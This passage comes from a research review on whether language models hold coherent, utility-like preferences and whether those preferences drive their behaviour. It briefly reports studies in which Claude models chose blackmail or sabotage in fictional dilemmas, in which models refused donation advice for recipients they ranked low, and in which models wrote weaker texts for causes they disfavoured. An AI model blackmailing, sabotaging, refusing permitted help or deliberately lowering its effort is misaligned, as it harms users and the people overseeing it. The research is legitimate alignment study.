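| Comparisons with reversed labels | 70.3 | 91.9 | 88.4 | 61.0 |
| REPAIR | 70.1 | 95.4 | 91.2 | 60.8 |
| REPAIR plus negated questions | 69.7 | 95.2 | 90.5 | 87.9 |

Most of the gain in transitivity came from training on the contradictory data. The share of groups with a cycle fell from 18.9 to 8.1 percent with the reversed labels left in, and REPAIR lowered it to 4.6 percent. The judge could learn a fairly consistent standard from inconsistent examples, as one would expect from the argument from generalization.

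REPAIR itself still seems to help. When Liu, Guo and colleagues cut the repaired data to the size of the original, transitivity was 96.3 percent, compared with 92.4 percent for the reversed labels. Transitivity also rose by 4.6 points in a second experiment, on ranking documents by their relevance to a search query. But the researchers had added the errors at random, which favours the method. REPAIR might do less well against position bias or clashes between criteria.

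A judge can also score high on transitivity by favoring a response for its position. The published procedure checks for cycles using each pair in only one order, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100 percent. Mistral-7B, an older open-weight model, scored 95.1 percent for transitivity on another set of summaries but gave the same verdict in both orders only 59.9 percent of the time. Position bias can't explain REPAIR's gain, since order-independence rose as well.

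The results for negation are more relevant to utility maximization. When asked which summary was better and then which was worse, the judge trained on repaired comparisons answered consistently 60.8 percent of the time, slightly less often than the untrained model. Only training on negated questions fixed this, and that training didn't improve transitivity. In the document experiment, consistency under negation again stayed close to its starting level until the researchers trained on it directly, which raised it from 63.1 to 85.5 percent.

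Removing contradictions from the judge's answers to one question did not make it consistent across two questions with the same content. A judge that scored each summary and used those scores for both questions would have answered them consistently. This judge may instead have learned how to answer one kind of question, or it may have misread "worse" after thousands of examples that asked about "better".

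### Training for consistency directly

Neither study rewards a model for giving consistent answers to separate prompts. *Position* (2026), which argues for self-consistency as a training goal, notes that current objectives mostly treat each input independently. It proposes adding a term to the loss that grows when answers to related inputs conflict. This term would penalize a model that recommended job A over job B to one user, B over C to a second, and C over A to a third, which filtering one prompt at a time does not do.

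*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes penalties based on theorems about rational choice. One of them penalizes inconsistent purchases. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit. When apples cost $1 and oranges $2, it buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. When the prices swap, it buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8 and had $2 left, so no utility function that rises with the amount of fruit fits both choices. The penalty is 0.2 because the contradiction disappears if we allow the model to waste a fifth of its budget.

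If a finite set of such choices passes the test, some utility function fits all of them. A developer could add the penalty to training without needing human labels. This would be a more direct way to build a utility maximizer than coherence filtering.

Consistency alone does not make the resulting model desirable. Andrews stresses that a model could satisfy every axiom with a terrible utility function. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives a similar warning in its title, and defines consistency training as rewarding similar outputs across related inputs without specifying what the outputs should be. A model that always gave the same harmful advice would score perfectly on that objective.

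*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies the idea to a model's stated rules and its behaviour. It uses reinforcement learning to make the rules predict the behaviour. If the model states a rule that requires refusing a request but then complies, training can fix the mismatch by changing either the behaviour or the rule.

### Whether trained consistency carries over

The most encouraging evidence is about beliefs. Andrews reports that Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate a program that updates its probabilities correctly, and that the improvement carried over to new tasks. He also reviews a study in which Chandak and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for forecasting real events accurately. The model's forecasts contradicted each other less after training, although the reward did not measure consistency.

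Accurate probabilities are consistent with each other, so rewarding accuracy indirectly rewards consistency, which explains that second result. Something similar applies to questions of logic. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tested 18 models on sets of about four related questions. The best model answered 83.0 percent of the individual questions correctly but was consistent on only 46.7 percent of the sets. If a set counts as consistent only when every answer is right, about 49 percent of sets would be consistent if errors were independent. The model may therefore be inconsistent only because it gets individual questions wrong. A preference between a library and a museum has no correct answer, so rewarding accuracy can't make such preferences consistent.

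Training can shape how a model chooses between gambles. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) used fine-tuning to give an open-weight model a chosen attitude to risk, and the model's choices then closely matched the target. But the researchers had picked the utility function themselves, whereas a filtered ranking of emails contains no attitude to risk for a model to learn.

Training on consistent choices can also make a model better at predicting choices without leading it to make any itself. *GARP-EFM* (2026) trained a forecasting model on the purchases of simulated utility maximizers. The model's errors in predicting what real people bought in an experiment fell by 17 to 31 percent, depending on how far ahead it forecast, even though most of those people did not buy like utility maximizers. The model learned useful patterns in demand from the simulated data, but it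 only predicted purchases and made none of its own.

Training can reduce harmful behaviour on one test without reducing it elsewhere. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used a test made up of fictional dilemmas in which Anthropic's Claude models sometimes chose blackmail or sabotage. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas with well-behaved responses, which reduced misbehaviour on the test from 22 to 15 percent. Adding reasoning about values to the responses reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger dataset of the same kind reduced it to about 1 percent. But training on cases close to the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

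Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on less similar material, conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave advice. This training used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the larger dataset, yet it did equally well on the original test and better in the audits. They conclude that teaching principles can be more effective than demonstrating good behaviour alone.

Their study shows that success on a test close to the training data is weak evidence of a general change. *ELSPR* and REPAIR both used tests of this kind, since they trained models to compare texts and then tested how the models compared texts. But the study was about conduct rather than coherence, so it doesn't show that gains from filtering are narrow.

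### Why results about judges may not apply to policies

Even a broad change in a judge might not appear in a policy. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models (judges) and language models (policies) on the same 1,000 comparisons, in which the harmful response was labeled as better. It then measured how often each model preferred harmful responses on other topics. The table gives the results for models trained on medical comparisons, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with direct preference optimization used to train the policy.

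| Topic | Untrained language model (%) | Trained policy (%) | Trained reward model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 16 | 69 | 99 |
| Law | 15 | 70 | 97 |
| Home safety | 15 | 56 | 100 |
| Relationships | 47 | 79 | 55 |

Training on comparisons about one topic also changed preferences on others. But the reward model changed more than the policy on most topics. No policy trained from Qwen3-8B preferred the harmful response more than half the time on any topic.

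Developers train a reward model to produce its score, while a policy's preference is measured by comparing how likely it is to write each response, without asking it to report a preference. This difference is a good reason not to assume that a policy will become 14 points more transitive because a judge did.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies measured whether a policy trained on filtered rewards ends up with more coherent preferences over outcomes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested Topological Consensus Rewards only for response quality. *Towards Acyclic Preference Evaluation of Language Models via Multiple Evaluators* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the published version of their work on PGED, also used cycle removal to select training data and again reported better performance. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found no study that ran the standard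 economic tests of utility maximization on models trained with the newer preference objectives.

The experiment would train copies of one base model in three ways, using the same prompts and the same judge. The first group would get rewards based on all the judge's verdicts, the second on the filtered verdicts, and the third on a random subset of the verdicts the same size as the filtered set. Each group would need several training runs, since a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

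Since most sets of responses contain no cycle, researchers could increase the contrast between the groups by choosing prompts where the judge often contradicts itself. They should also compare models whose responses are equally good, because filtering seems to improve writing slightly, and a more capable model might be more consistent for other reasons.

The tests would then cover choices that the judge never ranked:

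- Transitivity: the model chooses between pairs of outcomes, such as a new library or a new museum, with each question in both orders and several wordings. If 5 percent of triples are cyclic in one group and 4 percent in another, detecting the difference reliably would take about 6,700 independent triples per group.
- Independence: the model chooses between two lotteries, and then between the same lotteries after each has been mixed with a third. Andrews suggests a related test in which a model divides money between claims that pay out in different circumstances, such as rain or sunshine. The test checks whether one set of probabilities and one utility function explain every division.
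- Behaviour: the model works on a long task with tools and a budget, where the same trade-offs come up without anyone asking about preferences. Researchers would record whether it wastes resources by reversing its own choices, and whether its earlier answers predict what it does.

The model should answer the questions both immediately and after reasoning. Liu, Guo and colleagues found that on one set of summaries, Gemma-2-9B's transitivity fell from 94.8 to 74.0 percent when it reasoned before each verdict, so a result from immediate answers might not hold when the model reasons first.

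| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All three groups become equally more coherent than the base model | Training on any single-number reward increases coherence |
| The filtered group becomes more coherent than the other two, including about outcomes | Removing contradictions adds pressure of its own |
| The filtered group is more consistent only when it compares responses | The effect is limited to the judge's task |
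| No group becomes more coherent than the base model | Neither the reward nor the filter has a detectable effect |

The existing evidence makes a large advantage for the filtered group unlikely. REPAIR gave the model consistent labels directly for which summary was better, but the improvement did not extend to the question of which of the same summaries was worse. A policy gets a much weaker signal from the filter, and choosing between outcomes in the world differs more from its training than one question about the summaries differs from the other.

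## How consistent the choices of language models are

Nobody has measured whether filtering makes a policy's preferences more coherent, but several groups have measured how coherent the preferences of released models are. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time and concluded that a utility function describes the choices of larger models better. Studies from 2026 confirm part of this result but also find inconsistencies that the original tests were unlikely to catch.

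### Fitting a utility function to a model's choices

Mazeika and colleagues wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10 percent fall in global poverty, or an asteroid hitting the Earth. They showed the model two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked about each pair 20 times, ten times in each order, and recorded how often the model picked each outcome. Of the 124,750 possible pairs, they used only about 9,000, favouring pairs whose outcomes seemed close in utility and had not yet come up often.

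They then fitted a random utility model to the answers. The Bradley-Terry formula gives every option the same amount of noise, but their version, a Thurstonian model, gives each outcome its own. The utility of outcome x varies around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and

P(x beats y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose a new library has a mean utility 1 higher than a new museum, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then pick the library 84 percent of the time. If the museum's variance were 3.5, the figure would fall to 69 percent.

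To test the fit, researchers check whether it predicts choices between pairs that were not used in the fitting. In the conference version of the study, Mazeika and colleagues compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a program that answered at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out choices predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average share of answers for the favoured outcome | 90.3% | 58.7% |
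| Triples that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

The cycle rates in the table are correct only if the published logarithms are base 10. The random program's rate is higher than the 25 percent expected from coin flips without ties, so these rates may not be comparable with those from other studies.

Across all the models, the accuracy of the fitted utilities correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that Mazeika and colleagues used to measure capability. The cycle rate fell below 1 percent for the largest models.

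They also looked for utilities inside the models by training a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, to predict an outcome's utility while the model processed its description. The probe did little better than chance on a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, but on one with 70 billion it predicted choices nearly as well as the fitted utilities did. The larger model therefore contains information about how it will rank outcomes, though a probe can't show whether the model uses that information when it plans.

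### What forced choices can hide

Even leading models sometimes pick the same letter when the order of the options is swapped. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" in both orders. It consistently took the money when the sum was $10,000 and the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models express indifference in forced choices by always answering "A" or always answering "B". As evidence, they show that the utilities fit better after averaging over both orders.

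Averaging would also improve the fit if a model had a bias toward one letter strong enough to decide close cases. The step from $3,000 to $10,000 is too large for a small-improvement test, so the car example doesn't distinguish indifference from a preferential gap.

The measure of completeness has a similar weakness. Mazeika and colleagues treat a model's preferences as more complete when its answers are more decisive, but a model that flipped a coin once for each pair and then stuck to the result would be perfectly decisive. They acknowledge that decisive preferences could still be randomly arranged, so the held-out predictions matter more.

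To test whether wording mattered, the researchers translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options, rephrased the question, and placed it after long passages about software bugs. The utilities of GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini stayed highly correlated throughout. But when a list includes outcomes as different in value as a kayak and an asteroid impact, the correlation can remain high even if many close comparisons flip.

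Asking a model to play a character affects its choices far more. When Llama-3.3-70B answered as various American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and only 0.13 with those as Donald Trump. The same network can therefore produce very different utility functions, and a test that doesn't assign a character measures only the utilities of the character the model plays by default.

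The fitted utilities may also conflict with what the model says about its values. GPT-4o's utilities implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues note that the model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models from ten providers start on whichever task they chose, whereas in the experiments above nothing happened after the model answered. One set of tasks had 200 questions like those on the website Quora, and the other had 180 work assignments from GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks.

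The models had strong preferences. Their most and least preferred types of question were typically over 600 points apart on the Elo scale, which means a model would choose the former over the latter 97 percent of the time. The models preferred explaining concepts to recommending products, and avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

More capable models had fewer cycles. On the Quora-style questions, the correlation between capability and the logarithm of the cycle rate was −0.67. Part of this correlation came from position bias. Wang and colleagues randomized which task came first, so a model that always picked the first one would in effect choose tasks at random, and a quarter of its triples would be cyclic.

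After models with a strong position bias were removed, the correlation weakened only to −0.60 on the Quora-style questions, but it was just −0.25 on the work assignments. Only 13 models remained in the work-assignment test, so its data are compatible with any correlation from about −0.7 to about 0.35. The evidence for a link between capability and consistency is therefore good for the Quora-style questions but inconclusive for the work assignments.

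Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results, because a model whose choices form cycles is incoherent whatever the reason. That is fair if the question is whether somebody could exploit the model. The cycles matter less if the question is whether the model ranks the tasks themselves consistently, since a model with a consistent ranking can still be easily swayed by the order in which two tasks appear when it ranks them close together.

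### Small improvements that make an option less attractive

A more demanding test of consistency is whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved version of A to B. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and had a language model write three better and three worse versions of each, forming seven-step ladders. One ladder runs from a person feeling a faint flicker of contentment for ten minutes to the same person feeling happier than ever before.

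The researchers compared every step on each ladder with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each and in both orders. A model passes the test for one ladder and one alternative if it never picks the ladder option less often at one step than at the step before. MINT Lab's web summary of the study, *Incoherent Values?*, gives an example in which models choose between a person's happiness and saving an alligator's life. GLM-4.5, a Chinese open-weight model, became less likely to choose the person's happiness at two points where the happiness increased.

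When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time, so they generally recognized the improvements. But when they compared the steps with a fixed alternative, they passed only 59.5 percent of the tests.

The other 40 percent did not necessarily contain preference cycles. A model fails the test if it picks one version of A over B 95 percent of the time and a better version 85 percent of the time, even though it clearly prefers both to B. A cycle would require it to pick B over the better version most of the time. The test is also strict because a single fall anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure. If each of the six steps had an independent 8 percent chance of a fall, about 60 percent of ladders would pass.

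Letting models reason before answering usually helped.

| Model | Tests passed without reasoning (%) | Tests passed with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1 | 74.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3 | 58.6 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9 | 74.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5 | 70.7 |

The smallest GPT-5.4 model with reasoning did better than the largest without it, and the middle-sized one did best in both columns. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that reasoning matters more than scale. But the evidence on scale comes mainly from one model family, and they suggest that the smaller models may have become more coherent through distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs.

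Reasoning doesn't always help. GLM-4.5 did worse with it, and Xu and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning gave GPT-4-Turbo more cycles when it judged answers. With reasoning, models passed 89 percent of the tests about saving lives and species but only 39 percent of those about personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce disagreements in their training text, where people argue about freedom and religion more than about whether saving more lives is better.

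### When one ranking is not enough

Choices can be too irregular for a single ranking even if they contain no cycles. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. For example, if A beats B 70 percent of the time and B beats C 80 percent of the time, A must beat C at least 80 percent of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts 90 percent. A rate of 60 percent would break the condition, although A would still beat C more often than not.

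*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* applied this test to seven open-weight models. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice, the larger of two cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. The researchers estimated how large the violations would be if each model had one ranking and independent random noise. The real violations were larger for nearly every model and task, and they remained significant for every model and task when the researchers held the wording and order of the options fixed.

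This rules out the Bradley-Terry formula as an exact description, but it doesn't necessarily rule out the formula that Mazeika and colleagues used, because theirs lets some outcomes have more noise than others. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 2, 1 and 0, and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. Then A beats B 92 percent of the time and B beats C 63 percent of the time, but A beats C only 74 percent of the time. The condition fails even though the mean utilities give a single ranking.

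Actual cycles are a problem for both formulas because no single set of average utilities can produce them. For example, GPT-OSS-20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

To explain inconsistent choices, the researchers propose that a model contains several consistent rankings and uses one of them each time it answers. Like a group of voters, such a model can produce cycles even if every ranking is free of them. The researchers fitted a mixture of up to five rankings, each with its own amount of randomness. This mixture usually predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on moral dilemmas and half-lives.

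The number of rankings varied by task. Gemma 4 31B needed only one ranking on three of the four tasks, but about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the moral dilemmas, though the method was less reliable at recovering that many in tests on simulated data.

A model with more than one ranking doesn't necessarily have more than one set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third in population in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Cities have only one correct order by population, so this looks like confusion about Denver. The researchers also acknowledge that correlated errors could look like several rankings.

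### A test on seven moral principles

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for mixtures. They showed five models pairs of short scenes, each violating one of seven moral principles such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. They used six levels of severity and two presentation orders, giving 12 sets of choices per model. They read the models' probabilities for each answer directly instead of repeating the questions.

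| What the choices have to fit | Sets that fit |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least 50% of the time in every pair | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings | 13 of 60 |

The first row shows more consistency than it appears to. Each set of seven principles has 21 pairs. If a coin flip decided each pair, the results would fit a ranking only 0.24 percent of the time. Each set also has 35 triples, and a single cyclic triple makes the set fail.

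A model's choices can fit one ranking under the 50 percent rule and still fit no mixture of rankings. Suppose a model picks A over B 90 percent of the time, B over C 90 percent of the time, and A over C 55 percent of the time. These choices fit the ranking A, B, C because the model picks the higher-ranked option more than half the time in every pair. But if the model drew a ranking from a mixture for each answer, at least 80 percent of those rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, so it would pick A over C at least 80 percent of the time.

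The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because a mixture can predict choices better than a single ranking and still fail an exact test. The first study also pooled answers across several wordings and both orders to fit its mixtures, whereas Wasson and colleagues tested each order separately. When they averaged over severity and order, the choices of four of the five models fit both a single ranking and a mixture. Averaging may therefore explain some of the apparent success of mixtures.

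Wasson and colleagues consider the averaged rankings an artefact because, for three of the models, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. That alone is weak evidence, since seven principles can be ranked in 5,040 ways and an average of noisy rankings often differs from all of them. A stronger reason for doubt is that reversing the order of presentation changed the ranking, or which triples broke it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one set, Grok ranked physical harm as the worst violation in one order and second from last in the other, so an average over both orders doesn't describe its ranking in either.

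All five models answered without reasoning first, so these results may not hold for models that think before choosing.

### Choices about risk and delay

None of these rankings shows whether a model maximizes expected utility, because that depends on how it chooses between gambles. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by treating each gamble as another option. From a model's choices they fitted a utility to, say, an even chance of $100 or nothing, and compared it with the average of the utilities of $100 and nothing. The gap between the two shrank as models became more capable, and its average size had a correlation of −0.87 with MMLU scores.

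They also tested events whose probabilities the model had to estimate itself. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election should equal the average utility of wins by the possible Democratic candidates, weighted by their chances. The error again fell as models became more capable (correlation −0.68).

Agreement in these tests isn't automatic, since the fitted utilities come from how reliably the model picks one outcome over another, not from its attitude to risk. But the error may shrink with capability simply because less capable models give noisier answers, which makes their fitted utilities less accurate. This would happen even if models' attitudes to risk never changed. A model that merely placed every gamble somewhere between that gamble's best and worst outcomes would also avoid large errors. Mazeika and colleagues did not test independence directly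 by mixing two lotteries with the same third one, as in Allais's choices.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested how twelve models handle risk by having them choose between portfolios that differed in expected return and in the standard deviation of that return. When one portfolio had both a higher expected return and less risk, every model picked it. Their transitivity scores ranged from 0.857 to a perfect 1, and 11 of the 12 models scored above 0.95.

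Every model was averse to risk. The researchers described this with the utility

V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion. The estimates of β ran from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6 percent with a standard deviation of 10, and another returns 12 percent with a standard deviation of 35. At β = 0.003, their utilities are 5.6 and 7.9, so the model takes the riskier one. At β = 0.011, they are 4.5 and −3.1, and it takes the safer one.

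This formula is the expected value of a quadratic utility function. It fitted the open-weight models well, explaining 89 to 98 percent of the variation in how strongly they favoured one option. But a rule that penalized only the variance, μ − cσ², would probably fit almost as well, because μ² is small compared with σ² for most of the portfolios. That rule violates the independence axiom, so a good fit on these menus is not strong evidence of expected-utility maximization.

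The same models reacted to features that should not matter. When both options were the same portfolio, most models nearly always chose the same label. This is harmless when the portfolios are identical, but it can affect a close decision between different ones. Adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others also changed how strongly a model favoured one of the original two. Scores on this test ranged from 0.12 to 0.92, where 1 means no change. A score of 0.12 means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, enough to raise a 50 percent chance of choosing a portfolio to 94 percent. The test measures what economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives, which is different from the von Neumann-Morgenstern independence axiom. The study did not test that axiom.

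Fine-tuning directly on a utility function removed some of these problems but didn't improve every kind of consistency. The researchers trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B to have almost no risk aversion and a second to have more. On new portfolios, the quadratic formula then explained over 99 percent of the variation, up from 89 percent, and the score for treating identical portfolios equally rose from 0.84 to above 0.98. Sensitivity to a worse third option fell slightly in the first version but grew in the second, and the second version's transitivity fell from 0.99 to 0.96.

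Language models can also be inconsistent about delayed payments. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum in 1 to 60 months, and found that GPT-4o discounted the future hyperbolically, as people often do. Suppose an agent values a payment t months away at 1/(1 + 0.1t) of its face value. It takes $1,000 now over $1,050 next month, but prefers $1,050 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12. If it applies the same rule again a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. An agent that discounted by the same percentage every month would not switch. Hyperbolic discounting fitted better as models became more capable, so on this measure the more capable models were closer to this human inconsistency.

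### How a good fit can hide many violations

The results differ partly because the studies compare different options. Even if a model has one ranking and departs from it only through random noise, its cycle rate depends heavily on how far apart the options are in utility. The table uses the Bradley-Terry formula for three options, with equal gaps between neighbours and one choice per pair.

| Gap between neighbouring options | Chance of picking the better neighbour | Chance of a cycle |
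|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 73% | 12.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.4% |

Three outcomes drawn at random from Mazeika and colleagues' list, such as a kayak, a carbon tax and an asteroid impact, usually differ widely in value. Cycles should therefore be rare even in a model that has no stable preferences between outcomes of similar value. Neighbouring steps on Ajayi and colleagues' ladders are close in value, so the same model will look much less consistent on them.

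Accuracy on held-out pairs also does not show which kinds of choices the fitted utilities get wrong. At 92 percent accuracy, they would still predict the wrong choice for about 10,000 of the 124,750 possible pairs. These errors would matter little if they were random and confined to near ties. But they could also be concentrated on one topic, such as religion or personal freedom, where the model might consistently follow a different ranking.

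A single utility function can summarize a model's choices well overall and still get some of them systematically wrong. Someone who wants to predict whether a model prefers less poverty to a new kayak can rely on the fitted utilities. But someone trying to build a money pump needs only one cycle in the model's preferences, and would look for it where the utilities fit worst.

### Why capability is not evidence about the cause

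More capable models often make more consistent choices, but they also differ from less capable ones in many other ways. They have more parameters and usually more training text, and developers have often trained them longer at every stage. They may understand the questions better and be less swayed by the order of the options. Either would reduce cycles in their choices without changing what they value.

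Mazeika and colleagues also found that models' utilities become more alike as the models become more capable. They suspect this is because the models learn from overlapping text during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. If the consistency of their choices also comes from pretraining, training on preferences might add little to it.

Comparing a model before and after post-training would help show whether that training affects how consistent its choices are. A base model has had only pretraining, while a post-trained model has also learned to follow instructions and usually to produce responses that people or judges prefer. Mazeika and colleagues list only chat or instruction-following models, and Wang and colleagues name the lack of base models as a limitation of their study.

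Ajayi and colleagues did include one base model, an early version of GLM-4.5.

| Version of GLM-4.5 | Tests passed (%) | Fit of the best curve that never changes direction (R²) | Comparisons with a significant trend (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.1 | 0.964 | 87.4 |
| Post-trained, no reasoning | 79.5 | 0.957 | 79.1 |
| Post-trained, with reasoning | 70.7 | 0.955 | 75.8 |

MINT Lab considers the difference in tests passed strong support for the view that a base model is a blend of many possible characters and that post-training selects from them. If so, post-training would make a model's choices more coherent by making it answer as one character.

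The other two columns suggest that the base model responded to improvements about as regularly as the post-trained versions did but was less decisive, which may be the main reason its score is low. Suppose a post-trained model never picks the first three steps of a ladder over an alternative and always picks the last four. It passes because the rate at which it picks each step never falls from one step to the next. A base model whose rate climbs from 41 to 62 percent fails if the rate dips once along the way, even by a single percentage point.

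The researchers also scored the base model using its probabilities rather than repeated answers, and probabilities can reveal dips too small to show up in 20 trials. The gap of 60 to 69 points therefore probably overstates how much more coherent post-training made the model's values, though greater decisiveness is a real change in its choices.

Even a clear difference in consistency between base and post-trained models would not show that training on preferences caused it, because post-training also includes imitation of good answers and, for many recent models, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Testing one model after each of these stages could show when the consistency appears. If it appeared during training on comparisons, the cause could still be the single-number reward, which developers use whether or not they filter out cycles.

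## Whether measured preferences guide what models do

Even if one utility function fitted all of a model's choices between outcomes, the model might do nothing to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest. Someone who follows a foreign football league can rank every team in it without caring who wins. A model that picks a new library over a new museum may only be judging which is better, or answering as a helpful assistant would. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) similarly argues that experiments on pleasure and pain in language models don't clearly separate these states from preferences, value judgments and role-play.

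An outcome is a motive for a model if the model acts differently when its actions can help bring that outcome about. To maximize expected utility, the model must also account for how good the outcome is, how likely its action is to help, and the action's downsides.

| What researchers observe | Example | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of answer agree | The model prefers the library and also recommends donating to it | A consistent ranking |
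| Conduct changes when only the outcome changes | The model writes a better grant application when the money would go to the library | A motive |
| Conduct reflects the value, probability and cost of outcomes | The model gives up $50 to make the library much more likely, but not to make it slightly more likely | Maximization |

### Answers that agree with other answers

Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire at the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest fitted utility. The largest models chose that option more than 60 percent of the time, and the rate rose with capability (correlation 0.87). They call this utility maximization, but the test shows only consistency between two kinds of answer. No painting was at risk, and the model gave up nothing by naming one. A model that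 judged paintings by their fame would favor the same one in the open question and in the questions used to fit its utilities.

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring behavior. It measured how five leading models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations, then asked the models in separate conversations which of two recipients a user should support. The rankings based on these recommendations were almost identical to the original ones (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). But recommending a recipient is nearly the same task as preferring one, and the prompt described the decision as subjective, which may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

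The models also refused more often to give donation advice involving recipients they ranked low (correlations of 0.57 to 0.83). This is better evidence that their preferences influence what they do, because nobody had asked them to express a preference by refusing.

In such tests, it matters whether the model describes itself and acts in separate conversations. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* that when both happen in one conversation, some of the agreement between them comes from the shared context, not from a lasting disposition.

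### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested directly whether preferred outcomes motivate models. They had seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, choose between outcomes in four areas: saving the lives of people of different religions, saving the lives of people of different countries, saving the lives of animals of different species, and government policies. Utilities fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices.

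The models then wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the model's text won. The model wrote one text for an outcome in the top third of its own ranking and another for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without knowing the outcomes.

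If the preferences had motivated the models, the texts written for high-ranked outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2 percent of the comparisons that had a winner, with a 95 percent interval of 48.7 to 53.6 percent. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage.

The zero out of 28 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the judges called more than half of the pairs ties, leaving an average of 138 decided pairs per combination. With the correction for running 28 tests, the high-ranked side would have needed to win about 63 percent of those for the result to be statistically significant. The pooled figure is more informative. Even at the top of its interval, the high-ranked outcome would have produced the better text only about three more times per 100 pairs than the low-ranked one.

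Zhou and Ackerman also changed other parts of the prompt to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first text (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| Instruction to make a maximum effort against no such instruction | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
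| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The effort instruction worked in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models had room to improve. It made essays 17 words longer on average, while a high-ranked outcome added 0.3 words. The results for harmful outcomes, such as research on weapons that target ethnic groups, show that the models took some account of what the sponsor would fund.

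Other checks also found no incentive effect. Texts written for high-ranked outcomes did no better than texts written with the standard prompt, even though the effort instruction had easily improved on that prompt. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't produce an effect either.

Larger gaps in utility did not reliably produce larger differences in quality, although the win rate did reach 57.3 percent in the tenth of pairs with the largest gaps. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, attributes this to the policy questions, where models seem to have written worse texts for policies they ranked low. Together with the results for harmful outcomes, this suggests that models reduce their effort when a cause seems bad but don't increase it when a cause seems good. That resembles a learned rule against helping with harm more than maximization, since a maximizer would also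 try harder to save 1,000 people than to save one.

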